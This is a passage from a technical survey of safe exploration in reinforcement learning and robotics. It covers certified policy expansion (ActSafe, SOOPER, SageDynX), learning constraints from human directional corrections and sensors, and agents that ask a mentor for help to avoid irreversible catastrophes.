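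Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy model of a hovering craft with one state variable and one control. The craft failed four times over 20 short episodes and 196 samples, with the last failure in episode 15. The learned constraint underestimated the set of safe state-action pairs by 43%, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average, and by 10% at most.

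GP-ACL's tests measured the share of a region that the learned constraint classifies correctly. This measure can be misleading, because the constraint has to be accurate only where it restricts the policy.

This kind of accuracy is specific to one policy. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the preferred policy with random actions, every unsafe action became critical. The learner had to map nearly everything, and it underestimated the safe set by only 9% after 197 samples. They acknowledge that the critical set moves when the policy changes, so a craft with a new task might have to fail again to learn the new part of the boundary. GoOSE also learns only what its task requires, without planned failures, but it needs a sensor that measures how close the limit is and an assumption about how fast the hazard can change.

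### Starting from demonstrations

An expert's demonstrations could provide the starting region that SafeOpt and its successors need, but several conditions would have to hold:

- **The demonstrations must be safe by the sensor's standard.** The expert must have stayed within the same limit on the same hazard throughout. An expert with a soft constraint may have exceeded it occasionally, and a route that is safe for a light vehicle may not be safe for a heavy one.
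- **The robot must measure the margin itself.** A demonstrated point is within the limit, but possibly only just. SafeOpt therefore gives its starting points no margin until it has measured them. The demonstrations that are most informative for GP-ACL, which press against the boundary, are the worst places to expand from because they have no margin there.
- **The robot must be able to move around within the region.** SafeMDP and GoOSE require a path inside the starting region between any two of its states. A one-way demonstration meets this condition only if the robot can drive the route in reverse. If the robot may slip, the region also has to be wide enough to contain the slips, or the robot must be able to stay still safely.
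- **Someone must know how fast the hazard can change.** Demonstrations show where the expert went, which says little about how steeply the hazard rises beside the route.

To start, the robot needs only one safe place where it can stand still. Demonstrations that meet these conditions mainly save time by enlarging the starting region.

### Permitted regions that stay out of reach

Suppose the hazard in the worked example exceeds 1 between 6 and 8 metres and then falls to 0.3. The robot can never certify the far side as safe from the near side, because a reading that certified a point at 9 metres would also certify every closer point, including the forbidden strip. That can't happen if the assumed maximum rate of change is correct.

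Methods that certify places as safe directly from a Gaussian process have much the same limit. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard methods of this kind explore only near their starting data, because confidence in safety falls with distance from the measured points. An expert can supply safe data from each separate region. Li and colleagues instead use plentiful data from a related task, such as a simulation of the same machine, which can reveal safe regions on the far side of a forbidden one. The result depends on how closely the two tasks match, since a simulation that places a safe region wrongly could send the machine into a forbidden one.

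*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach for robots that are choosing a control policy, where the separate regions consist of policy settings instead of places. SafeOpt assumes a trial can't be interrupted, but a robot can stop a bad policy before it does harm. GoSafe first learns from which states a known backup policy can still keep the robot safe. It then tries settings outside the certified region and switches to the backup when the robot is about to leave those states. Baumann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. ActSafe and SOOPER also expand a set of policies, relying on a learned model of the robot's dynamics.

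GoSafe can jump between separate groups of settings because the robot doesn't have to pass through the settings in between. But a rover has to cross the ground between two places, so a rover completely surrounded by forbidden ground can't reach the safe ground beyond, even with a perfect map of it.

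## Relaxing a cautious policy as its model improves: ActSafe and SOOPER

A racing car's controller may have an exact map of the tyre barriers but be unable to predict how far the car will slide if it brakes late. Certifying places, as GoOSE does, is of limited use here because whether the car hits a barrier depends on how it drives the whole lap. ActSafe and SOOPER therefore work with whole policies. Both learn a model of how the car responds, estimate how wrong that model could be, and allow only policies that should stay within the cost budget even if the model is that wrong. As they collect more data, the possible error shrinks and they can allow faster driving.

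### Certifying a policy under every plausible model

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the state $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, and that nobody knows $f$. After $n$ episodes, a Gaussian process fitted to the car's runs gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The plausible models $\mathcal{F}_n$ are the functions that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction everywhere. Let $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$ if $f$ is the true model. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, certify a policy if

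$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,f) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget. If the true model is among the plausible ones, every certified policy meets the budget. Their formal definition also admits policies that are close enough to a certified one, much as a rover's reading certifies the ground nearby.

Here is an example with a budget of 1:

| Policy | Reward | Plausible expected cost | Certified? |
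|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lap | 5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes |
| Slow lap with hard braking on the straight | 4 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Yes |
| Fast lap | 10 | 0.4 to 2.5 | No |

A car that always picks the certified policy with the highest reward drives the slow lap every time and learns almost nothing about braking. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means choosing the policy that might turn out to be best. This works when the agent can try that policy and find out. Here the car can't try the fast lap because it isn't certified. The slow lap is still the best choice among the certified policies, so the car stays stuck, like the robot that never asked about the disputed door.

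The braking test earns less, but it shows how well the tyres grip. If the new data narrow the fast lap's plausible cost to between 0.5 and 0.8, the car may drive it and earn 10.

### ActSafe's two stages

In the *expansion stage*, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task's reward. It looks for the certified policy that would pass through the most uncertainty,

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \text{ certified}}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{n}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big],$$

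runs it, and updates the model and the certified set. In the *reward stage*, ActSafe looks for the certified policy that earns the most.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the policy's reward is also within $\eta$ of that of the best policy that successive expansions can reach. The proof assumes at least one policy already known to be safe, Gaussian noise, and known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and the cost can change. It also assumes a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are, the same kind of bound that nobody knows how to derive for SafeOpt.

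The required number of episodes grows with $T^6/\eta^2$, where $T$ is the episode length and $\eta$ is the target error. With 1,000 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a target error of 100 (10% of the highest possible total), that factor alone is 100 trillion. ActSafe's longest experiments ran for about 5,000 episodes, so the theorem doesn't explain why they reached good policies.

### What ActSafe achieved

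The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems, a pendulum with a speed limit and a pole on a cart that must stay near the centre. The pendulum's budget was zero, so any cost violated its constraint. ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration on either system. A version that relied on the mean prediction incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety conditions. Both ended with higher rewards than ActSafe. Even in these tests, ActSafe departed from the theory by replacing the maximum over plausible models with the worst of a set of simulated runs.

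For robots that see only camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. It adds the networks' disagreement, multiplied by a hand-set weight, to the predicted safety cost. On navigation tasks with a safety-cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but had a much lower safety cost. However, each run began with 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count, because an untrained network can't predict what is safe.

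The expansion stage mattered most where rewards were rare. In three such tasks, ActSafe collected far more reward than a version that pursued only the task's reward, and it exceeded the budget once. On a version of the cart task with rare rewards, the constraint reduced the exploration needed. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored useless regions.

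### SOOPER's takeover rule

ActSafe may perform the task arbitrarily badly during its expansion stage, because that stage doesn't optimize for the task. SOOPER, introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), learns while doing the task. It starts from a conservative *prior policy*, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that meets the budget under every initially plausible model. A new policy drives the car as long as switching to the prior would still keep the car within the budget.

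Before each action $a_t$, SOOPER checks whether

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \gamma^t\, \bar Q^c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; \epsilon .$$

Here $\bar Q^c$ is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ once and following the prior from then on. At each step, it adds the predicted cost and a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ for the model's uncertainty. If the check fails, the agent follows the prior for the rest of the episode.

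Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting:

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted cost of the action, then the prior | Penalty for uncertainty | Total | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | New policy |
| Before the bend, early in training | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Prior |
| Before the same bend, later in training | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | New policy |

The action before the bend has the same predicted cost in both episodes, so the new policy keeps control in the later episode only because the model's uncertainty has fallen.

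### How the takeover enters planning

SOOPER tries riskier driving in its learned model, where a crash does no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the takeover rule would hand control to the prior policy. The new policy then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from that point.

Suppose a shortcut would earn a reward of 9 if the new policy could finish it, but the prior policy would take over halfway, when the new policy had earned 1, and would earn 3 more. A longer route earns 6 without a takeover. SOOPER values the shortcut at 4, so it takes the longer route. A planner that ignored the takeover would value the shortcut at 9, try it on the real car and lose control to the prior policy every time.

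Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. On the cart and in a simulated race car, costs fell and the prior policy took over less and less often with the early endings in place, but costs stayed high without them. Because a takeover ends the simulated run, SOOPER can also train the new policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate constraint.

SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward so that it keeps expanding what it may do. The size of the bonus sets the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward. In tests on the cart, too small a bonus left the safe region unexplored, and too large a bonus wasted episodes on exploration.

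### SOOPER's guarantee

SOOPER has the same kind of safety guarantee as ActSafe, with expected cost inside the budget in every episode with high probability. Its guarantee about reward covers the learning period as well as the final policy. Over $N$ episodes, the total shortfall against the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that about $N\log N$ measurements could give about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows very slowly, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. If it grows faster than about the seventh root of $N$, as it can when the dynamics are rough, the bound grows faster than $N$ and no longer guarantees any improvement.

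The proof makes most of the same assumptions about noise and smoothness. It also assumes that from every state the prior incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. This condition matters for reward because, if the prior drove well at low speed but braked badly at high speed, every fast approach would have a high estimated cost. The prior would then take over even where the best policy would stay within budget.

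The penalty weight in the proof is far too large to use. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, $\beta=3$, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the formula gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.99}{0.01}\times(1+\sqrt4)\times\frac{3}{0.1} = 8{,}910 .$$

An uncertainty of 0.001 at each step would then add about 890 to the estimated cost of an episode. This exceeds the budget of 25, so the prior policy would always be in control. Wendl and colleagues tried several uncertainty weights on the cart task and found that smaller ones led to higher reward.

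### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the prior with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let SOOPER learn in the unaltered environment. They compared it with SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy, and with two standard algorithms that don't guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that stayed within budget.

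SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward while keeping the average cost within budget.

A prior policy that can already do something useful also speeds up learning. In one test, a robot had to reach a target half the size of the one its prior policy was trained on. Using SOOPER and starting from that policy, it learned faster than a robot whose backup policy only braked. Versions that learned the new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a good prior to fall back on.

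### Learning without resets

Both algorithms assume that someone puts the car back at the start after each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement and uses a hard constraint, which keeps every state and control input within known limits at all times. Its algorithm, SageDynX, replans while the robot is operating. Each plan must stay within the limits under every plausible model and end in a region where the robot is known to be able to stay safe. The robot must always be able to return to that region, but it doesn't have to do so between plans.

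A robot with an uncertain model can't steer exactly to the states where it plans to collect data, but Prajapat and colleagues prove that this doesn't stop it from learning. If the robot gets close to the planned state, it collects the intended data. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been wrong along the way, and the data collected on that path correct it.

By this argument, exploration is guaranteed to end after a finite number of rounds. By then, the robot has certified essentially every policy that is safe by a small margin and connected to its starting policies. SageDynX usually stops sooner. It compares the most reward the robot could earn under the most favourable plausible model with the least it would earn with a certified policy, and stops once the two nearly agree, because further exploration can't gain much.

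Prajapat and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs a number of samples that grows at least as $1/\eta^2$. For very smooth dynamics, they describe their own algorithm as matching this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With four state variables and an error of 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound for their algorithm, ignoring constants.

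The margin can't be smaller than an amount set by the noise, and the robot must be able to move freely within its initial safe region. The guarantee about reward also requires the robot to already know the dynamics there accurately. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, SageDynX's cumulative shortfall was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One never updated its model, and the other explored first and pursued reward afterwards, as ActSafe does.

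### Whether caution relaxes without violations

The proofs guarantee safe exploration, but ActSafe and SOOPER call an episode "safe" if its expected cost is within budget, so single runs may still exceed it. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps allows a robot to spend 2.5% of its time in contact with obstacles, and the experiments average costs over 50 or 128 episodes, so a few bad episodes may not show. The pendulum test, which had a budget of zero, is better evidence that exploration can avoid violations, but it involved only one simple system.

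The deep-learning versions have no guarantee even for expected cost. An ensemble's disagreement may be smaller than its true error, and the penalty weights are set by trial and error. Still, the results suggest that a rough allowance for uncertainty is often enough. In an ActSafe experiment that moved a robot between simulated environments with different motors and friction, the robot transferred safely every time only with both this allowance and one other feature.

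*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from the same research group, notes that earlier methods lose their guarantees when they approximate the worst plausible model in practice. Its algorithm, SBSRL, tries to avoid this by using the sampled models described earlier, with a slightly tighter budget. However, the proof often requires an impractical number of models. With four state variables, an irregularity bound of 3 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires at least 200 million. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in its experiments.

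SBSRL also balances exploration and reward more simply. It pursues reward unless the resulting run would provide too little information, in which case it explores. On the pendulum, it reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that used three or five episodes of pure exploration.

How far an agent can relax its caution also depends on the policy it starts with. Suppose a car's prior policy passes an obstacle on the left, and the faster route is on the right. Changing one route gradually into the other would at some point send the car straight into the obstacle. The guarantees for SBSRL and SageDynX therefore don't cover the route on the right. SOOPER's theorem does compare its reward with that of the best safe policy overall, but it relies on a prior that acts partly at random, so that every action has some chance of occurring.

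### When the cost comes from an expert

All these methods take the constraint as given. The basic theory of ActSafe and SOOPER assumes a known cost function, and SageDynX assumes known limits. If the agent has inferred the cost from an expert's behaviour, the proofs apply to the inferred cost, but the true cost may be higher.

An agent can allow for errors of known size. If the inferred cost is too low by at most 0.01 per step, a 1,000-step episode may cost 10 more than predicted, so the agent should plan with a budget of 15 instead of 25. An error of 0.025 per step would use up the whole budget. More generally, the agent could certify a policy only if it meets the budget under every plausible cost function as well as every plausible model:

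$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le\epsilon .$$

The safety argument still holds if the true cost is in the set $\mathcal{C}$. But as BEAR's analysis showed, demonstrations can reveal where a cost lies without revealing how large it is. The size doesn't matter under a hard constraint, but under a soft one $\mathcal{C}$ would have to include very large costs, and the agent would avoid the place completely.

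*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a hazard whose cost the model underestimates from one that is missing from the cost function altogether. The omission is worse because no amount of simulation will reveal it. If the expert never had a reason to drive on wet grass, the inferred cost of doing so may be zero, in which case every plausible model assigns it zero cost.

Demonstrations are more useful as a source of the initial safe policy. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), which introduced CoCoRL, uses the fact that mixtures of safe policies are also safe. If two demonstrated policies each meet the budget, an agent that picks one at random each episode also meets it, because its expected cost is an average of theirs. This holds for any cost function, so such a mixture could serve as SOOPER's prior, although the takeover rule would still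 need a cost to track.

Wendl and colleagues extend SOOPER to an unknown cost by learning it along with the dynamics and adding its possible error to the prediction. That error shrinks because the agent observes the cost of what it does. When the cost is inferred from an expert, the agent doesn't observe it. By driving more laps, the car could learn how its tyres grip on a gravel strip beside the track, but not whether it is allowed to drive there. It has to treat the strip as forbidden until someone tells it otherwise, however good its model becomes.

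## Human corrections and requests for help during deployment

A passenger can tell the car about the gravel strip during the drive. SABRE makes its queries between runs, but a robot can also learn while it works, from a person who nudges it, from its own sensors, or from a supervisor it asks for help. The new evidence changes what the robot does next, often within a second, so a mistaken correction takes effect just as quickly.

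### What a nudge reveals

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets a person correct a robot by indicating roughly the right direction with a push or a key press. The robot ignores how hard the person pushes, so an exaggerated correction does no extra harm.

The robot uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It knows the cost $J$ of its task but not the constraint, which it writes as a weighted sum of known features of the planned trajectory $\xi$:

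$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0 .$$

The robot has to learn the weights $\theta$. At each step it minimises

$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\!\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big),$$

where the second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, and $\gamma$ sets how far the robot keeps away from it.

Two assumptions turn a nudge into evidence about the true weights $\theta_H$. First, the person steps in while the plan is still permitted, so $g_{\theta_H}(\xi) < 0$. (Correcting a car after it has crashed is pointless.) Second, the correction $a$ reduces $B$ under the true weights, at least on average:

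$$\langle a, \nabla B(\xi,\theta_H)\rangle \le 0 .$$

The robot discards all weights that fail either condition. The first condition is linear in $\theta$, and the second becomes linear after multiplying by the margin $-g_\theta$, so each removes everything on one side of a line, or of a hyperplane if there are more than two weights.

The line from the second condition always passes through the robot's current guess of the weights. The robot has already minimised $B$ under those weights, so a small push in any direction leaves $B$ unchanged.

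### One cut in two dimensions

The simplest test is a pendulum that has to swing upright while its angular speed plus 0.6 times its angle stays below 3. The robot knows the limit of 3 but has to learn the two weights, whose true values are $(0.6, 1)$ for angle and angular speed. It starts by assuming that each weight lies between −6 and 2, and its first guess is the centre of that square, $(-2,-2)$.

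Say that the next planned state has an angle of 1 and a speed of 2. Its true score is 2.6, which is close to the limit, so the person pushes against the motion. In one time step, a unit of opposing torque reduces the speed by 0.06 and leaves the angle unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the cut follows in three steps:

1. Under the current guess, the margin is $3-(-2-4) = 9$. Since the push leaves $B$ unchanged there, its effect on the task cost must be $-\frac{0.1}{9}\times(-2)\times(-0.06) = -0.00133$.
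2. For any other weights, the second condition is therefore
$$-0.00133 + \frac{0.1\times(-0.06\,\theta_2)}{3-\theta_1-2\theta_2} \le 0 .$$
3. Multiplying by the margin and simplifying gives $\theta_1 - 2.5\,\theta_2 \le 3$.

The guess lies on this line, and the true weights are on the side the robot keeps. Keeping only that side reduces the area of possible weights from 64 to 32. The first condition, that the plan was permitted, requires $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 < 3$ and removes another 2.25 of area from the square's upper right corner. In total, this one push eliminates 54% of the possible weights.

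### How many corrections the robot needs

A guess near the edge of the remaining region might remove only a sliver. The robot therefore guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. According to Xie and colleagues, each correction then removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the volume, and the number of corrections is at most

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\tau_r\,\rho^r/V_0)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil .$$

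Here $V_0$ is the starting volume, $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions, and $\rho$ is the radius of a ball of weights that would satisfy the person. The bound holds because correct cuts never remove any of this ball, so the region can't become smaller than the ball.

For the pendulum, with $\rho = 0.02$, the formula gives 16. The paper prints 17.28, apparently because it leaves out the factor $\pi$. Over 50 simulated runs, the robot needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

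With two weights, the claim that each cut removes at least half the region is slightly too strong. If the remaining region is a triangle, the centre of the largest ellipse inside it is its centroid, and a cut through the centroid can leave 5/9 of the area. If every cut left that much, the pendulum would need 19 corrections. The choice of guess mattered little in this test, since guessing at random within the region took 11.9 corrections on average.

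### Detecting a wrong starting range

If the true weights lie outside the starting box, each correct cut still keeps the side that contains them, so the remaining region shrinks to nothing against a wall of the box. After $K-1$ corrections, the robot checks whether its guess is very close to a wall, and if so reports that the starting range was probably wrong. In one test, the box allowed weights only up to 0.8, but the true weight was 1. The guesses moved to the edge of the box, and the run stopped after seven corrections.

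This check may miss a constraint that lacks a feature. If people care how full a jug is and no feature measures that, no weights inside or outside the box are right. The proof then does not show where the region will shrink.

### User studies

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people from their university.

| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
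| Fly a simulated drone through a gate it can't detect | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Move a simulated arm through a slot it can't detect | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water into a sink with a real arm as it moves past | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

The drone's initial constraint was so conservative that the drone did not approach the gate, and a few corrections were enough to get it moving. Corrections can therefore relax a constraint as well as tighten it.

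The theorem doesn't explain why so few corrections were enough. The drone had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even if the acceptable weights filled a ball with a radius of 18, a tenth of each weight's range, the bound would be about 970 corrections. The drone probably needed far fewer because it had to learn only part of the constraint. All its targets were higher than the gate, so people corrected it mostly near the gate's top edge, and the learned boundary resembles only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate. They recommend training on more varied targets, and GP-ACL's method of choosing starts and goals might help to select them.

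The robots also violated constraints while learning. Participants could reset the drone after a collision, and the researchers sealed the jug's nozzle until training ended. Outside the laboratory, the person supervising the robot would need an emergency stop.

### Updating the constraint from sensors

A robot that can sense obstacles needs less supervision. Chou and colleagues' 2020 planner starts with a probability distribution over the obstacles that would explain the demonstrations. One version looks for the route with the fewest expected violations. Another picks the route with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of being safe.

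For example, a drone has to cross a wall whose top is equally likely to be at any height from 1 to 3 metres:

| Flying height | Cost | Probability of clearing the wall | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| 2.5 m | 8 | 75% | 10.7 |
| 1.5 m | 6 | 25% | 24 |

The drone sets off at 2.5 metres. If its laser scanner shows on the way that the wall is higher than that, the top must be between 2.5 and 3 metres, so the drone climbs to 3. If the scanner shows free space at 2 metres, the drone can descend.

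A robot arm can detect from the torque in its joints that it has touched something, but not exactly where. Chou and colleagues record such a contact as a set of points, at least one of which is forbidden, and rule out only the candidate constraints that permit every point in the set.

Planning a new route can take too long in flight, so the robot can prepare alternatives in advance. It needs them only for places on its route forbidden by a constraint it has not ruled out, as long as its model covers every kind of obstacle it meets.

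Chou and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that carried an unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The planner averaged 0.54 constraint violations per task, compared with 1.30 for a planner that tried to satisfy a random sample of the plausible constraints and 9.10 for one that avoided only places known to be forbidden. In a maze, the drone used a laser scanner and an extra rule that kept it out of situations where a collision would be unavoidable. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that accepted only routes guaranteed to be safe.

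In the first of these tests, the drone sometimes learned about a constraint by violating it. This may be acceptable for a light bump or a brief overload, but not for a fall down stairs.

### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent faces two doors that look the same. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't come back out of either. An agent that can learn only by trying has an even chance of picking the low-reward door, whatever algorithm it uses, so it needs another source of information, such as a *mentor* who can say which door to take.

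Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a single goal, which is to avoid irreparable harm. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids a catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The probability of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$:

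$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,y_t) .$$

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. That is too weak when mistakes can be catastrophic, because an agent with a catastrophe risk of $1/\sqrt T$ at each step meets the standard. Over 10,000 steps, its risk is 1% per step and its chance of surviving them all is about $10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows.

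A mentor alone doesn't guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their counterexample, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes roughly 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one, even though the mentor would certainly have done so.

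### When the rate of questions can fall

The result changes under these conditions:

- **Similar situations have similar safe actions.** Using the mentor's action from $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, for some fixed $L$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far apart two situations are.
- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force the best possible learner to make. A finite VC dimension is also enough if situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.
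- **The mentor is consistent and always available.** The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers each question before the agent acts.

The algorithm uses an ordinary learner to propose an action, then checks whether the situation is familiar. The agent searches its memory for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance to that situation exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks the mentor at random so that the learner keeps improving.

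For example, suppose a mentor braked at position 0.300 and accelerated at 0.500, and the agent asks for help when the mentor's nearest example of the proposed action is more than 0.01 away. At 0.305, if the learner proposes braking, the agent brakes without asking because the mentor braked only 0.005 away. If the learner proposes accelerating, the agent asks because the nearest example is 0.195 away. The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and this familiarity test limits the harm each can do. With a suitable threshold, the total risk approaches zero.

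The 2025 sequel extends the guarantee from survival to reward. Under some earlier definitions, an agent's performance depended only on how well it acted in the states it had reached, so an agent trapped in a bad state counted as perfect because no action there could do better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. They treat any move to a worse state than the mentor would have reached as a kind of catastrophe. Such a move can reduce reward by at most one unit per step for the rest of the run, so the total loss is at most about $T$ times the bound on catastrophe risk.

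With situations described by $n$ numbers, both the loss of reward and the number of questions grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss and the rate of questions therefore fall to zero, but very slowly:

| Numbers describing each situation | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | $10^{24}$ |
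| 10 | $10^{44}$ |

At one step per second, $10^8$ steps take about three years and $10^{12}$ take about 32,000 years. The agent must ask so many questions because it starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect existing data to help considerably, and demonstrations could supply some of the first answers. They also acknowledge that measuring familiarity perfectly is an unsolved problem and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

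### If a correction is wrong

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in Xie and colleagues' user studies. One participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and couldn't correct the drone afterwards, because it had permanently discarded the right weights. If 1% of corrections caused the right weights to be discarded, about 15% of trials with 16 corrections would include at least one such correction.

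Xie and colleagues suggest filtering out suspicious corrections statistically or allowing some slack in each cut, but they haven't tested either idea. With slack, the cut no longer passes through the robot's guess, so it may remove very little, and the bound on the number of corrections no longer holds.

Their proof suggests another remedy. After one wrong cut, later correct cuts shrink the remaining region toward the wrong cut's line, just as they shrink it toward the wall of a box that excludes the truth. The existing check covers only the box's walls. A robot that stored all its corrections could also check the line from each one, drop the suspect correction and recompute the region from the rest.

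A robot could also lower the probability of a hypothesis instead of deleting it. If the robot assumes that 5% of corrections are wrong, each correction changes the odds between two competing hypotheses by a factor of 19. Starting from even odds, one wrong correction leaves the true hypothesis at 1 to 19, and two correct ones then bring it to 19 to 1. However, the robot can never be completely certain that an action is permitted.

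The learner in the 2025 algorithm also tolerates mistakes by the mentor. When a candidate policy disagrees with the mentor, the learner multiplies that policy's weight by about 0.37 instead of deleting it. The familiarity test doesn't tolerate mistakes, because a wrong answer stays in memory and makes the same action look familiar in every similar situation. The theorem doesn't cover these mistakes, since it assumes that the mentor's answers all come from one policy.

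A robot can sometimes detect that its model itself is wrong. In another experiment by Chou and colleagues, a simulated robot arm reached around a shelf that it represented as a single box, and bumped into an object missing from its model. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the contact and the free space the arm had already passed through, so the planner added a second box, doubling the number of unknown parameters from 6 to 12, and found a new route. The arm reached its goal after moving its joints by a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a version without demonstrations or box-shaped obstacles. The recovery was slow because finding a route took 5 to 20 minutes. A false alarm from the contact sensor could also have made the planner add an obstacle that wasn't there.

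### If the constraint changes

A rule that depends on something the agent can observe, such as leaving a longer gap when it rains, can stay the same when the weather changes. Changes to the rule itself are harder to handle, for example when a new owner wants the robot to keep further from people.

The method of Xie and colleagues allows a person's standards to vary within the set of acceptable weights. A larger change can move the right weights into a region the robot has already ruled out. Starting again takes little effort if it requires only 7 to 16 corrections, as in the user studies, but the robot has to detect that a restart is needed. If the remaining region shrinks to almost nothing against a boundary set by an old correction, the rule may have changed since that correction, so the robot could drop its oldest corrections first.

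Chou and colleagues' planner would have trouble with a moving obstacle. If the robot senses the obstacle only in its new position, it may keep avoiding the old one as well. If it also finds the old position empty, the new measurement contradicts the earlier one, and no number of boxes can fit both. The robot would have to give old measurements less weight, or discard them after a time.

The theorems about mentors allow the danger to vary from step to step, but they require the mentor's policy to stay fixed. The agent's random questions could still reveal a change in that policy. When one number describes each situation, the agent asks a random question about every 32 steps in a planned run of a million steps, and about every 100 steps in a run of 100 million, so it would take longer to notice a new rule in the longer run. If the rules may change at any time, the agent should keep asking at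 some minimum rate, which means giving up the goal of becoming fully self-sufficient.

### If help comes too late

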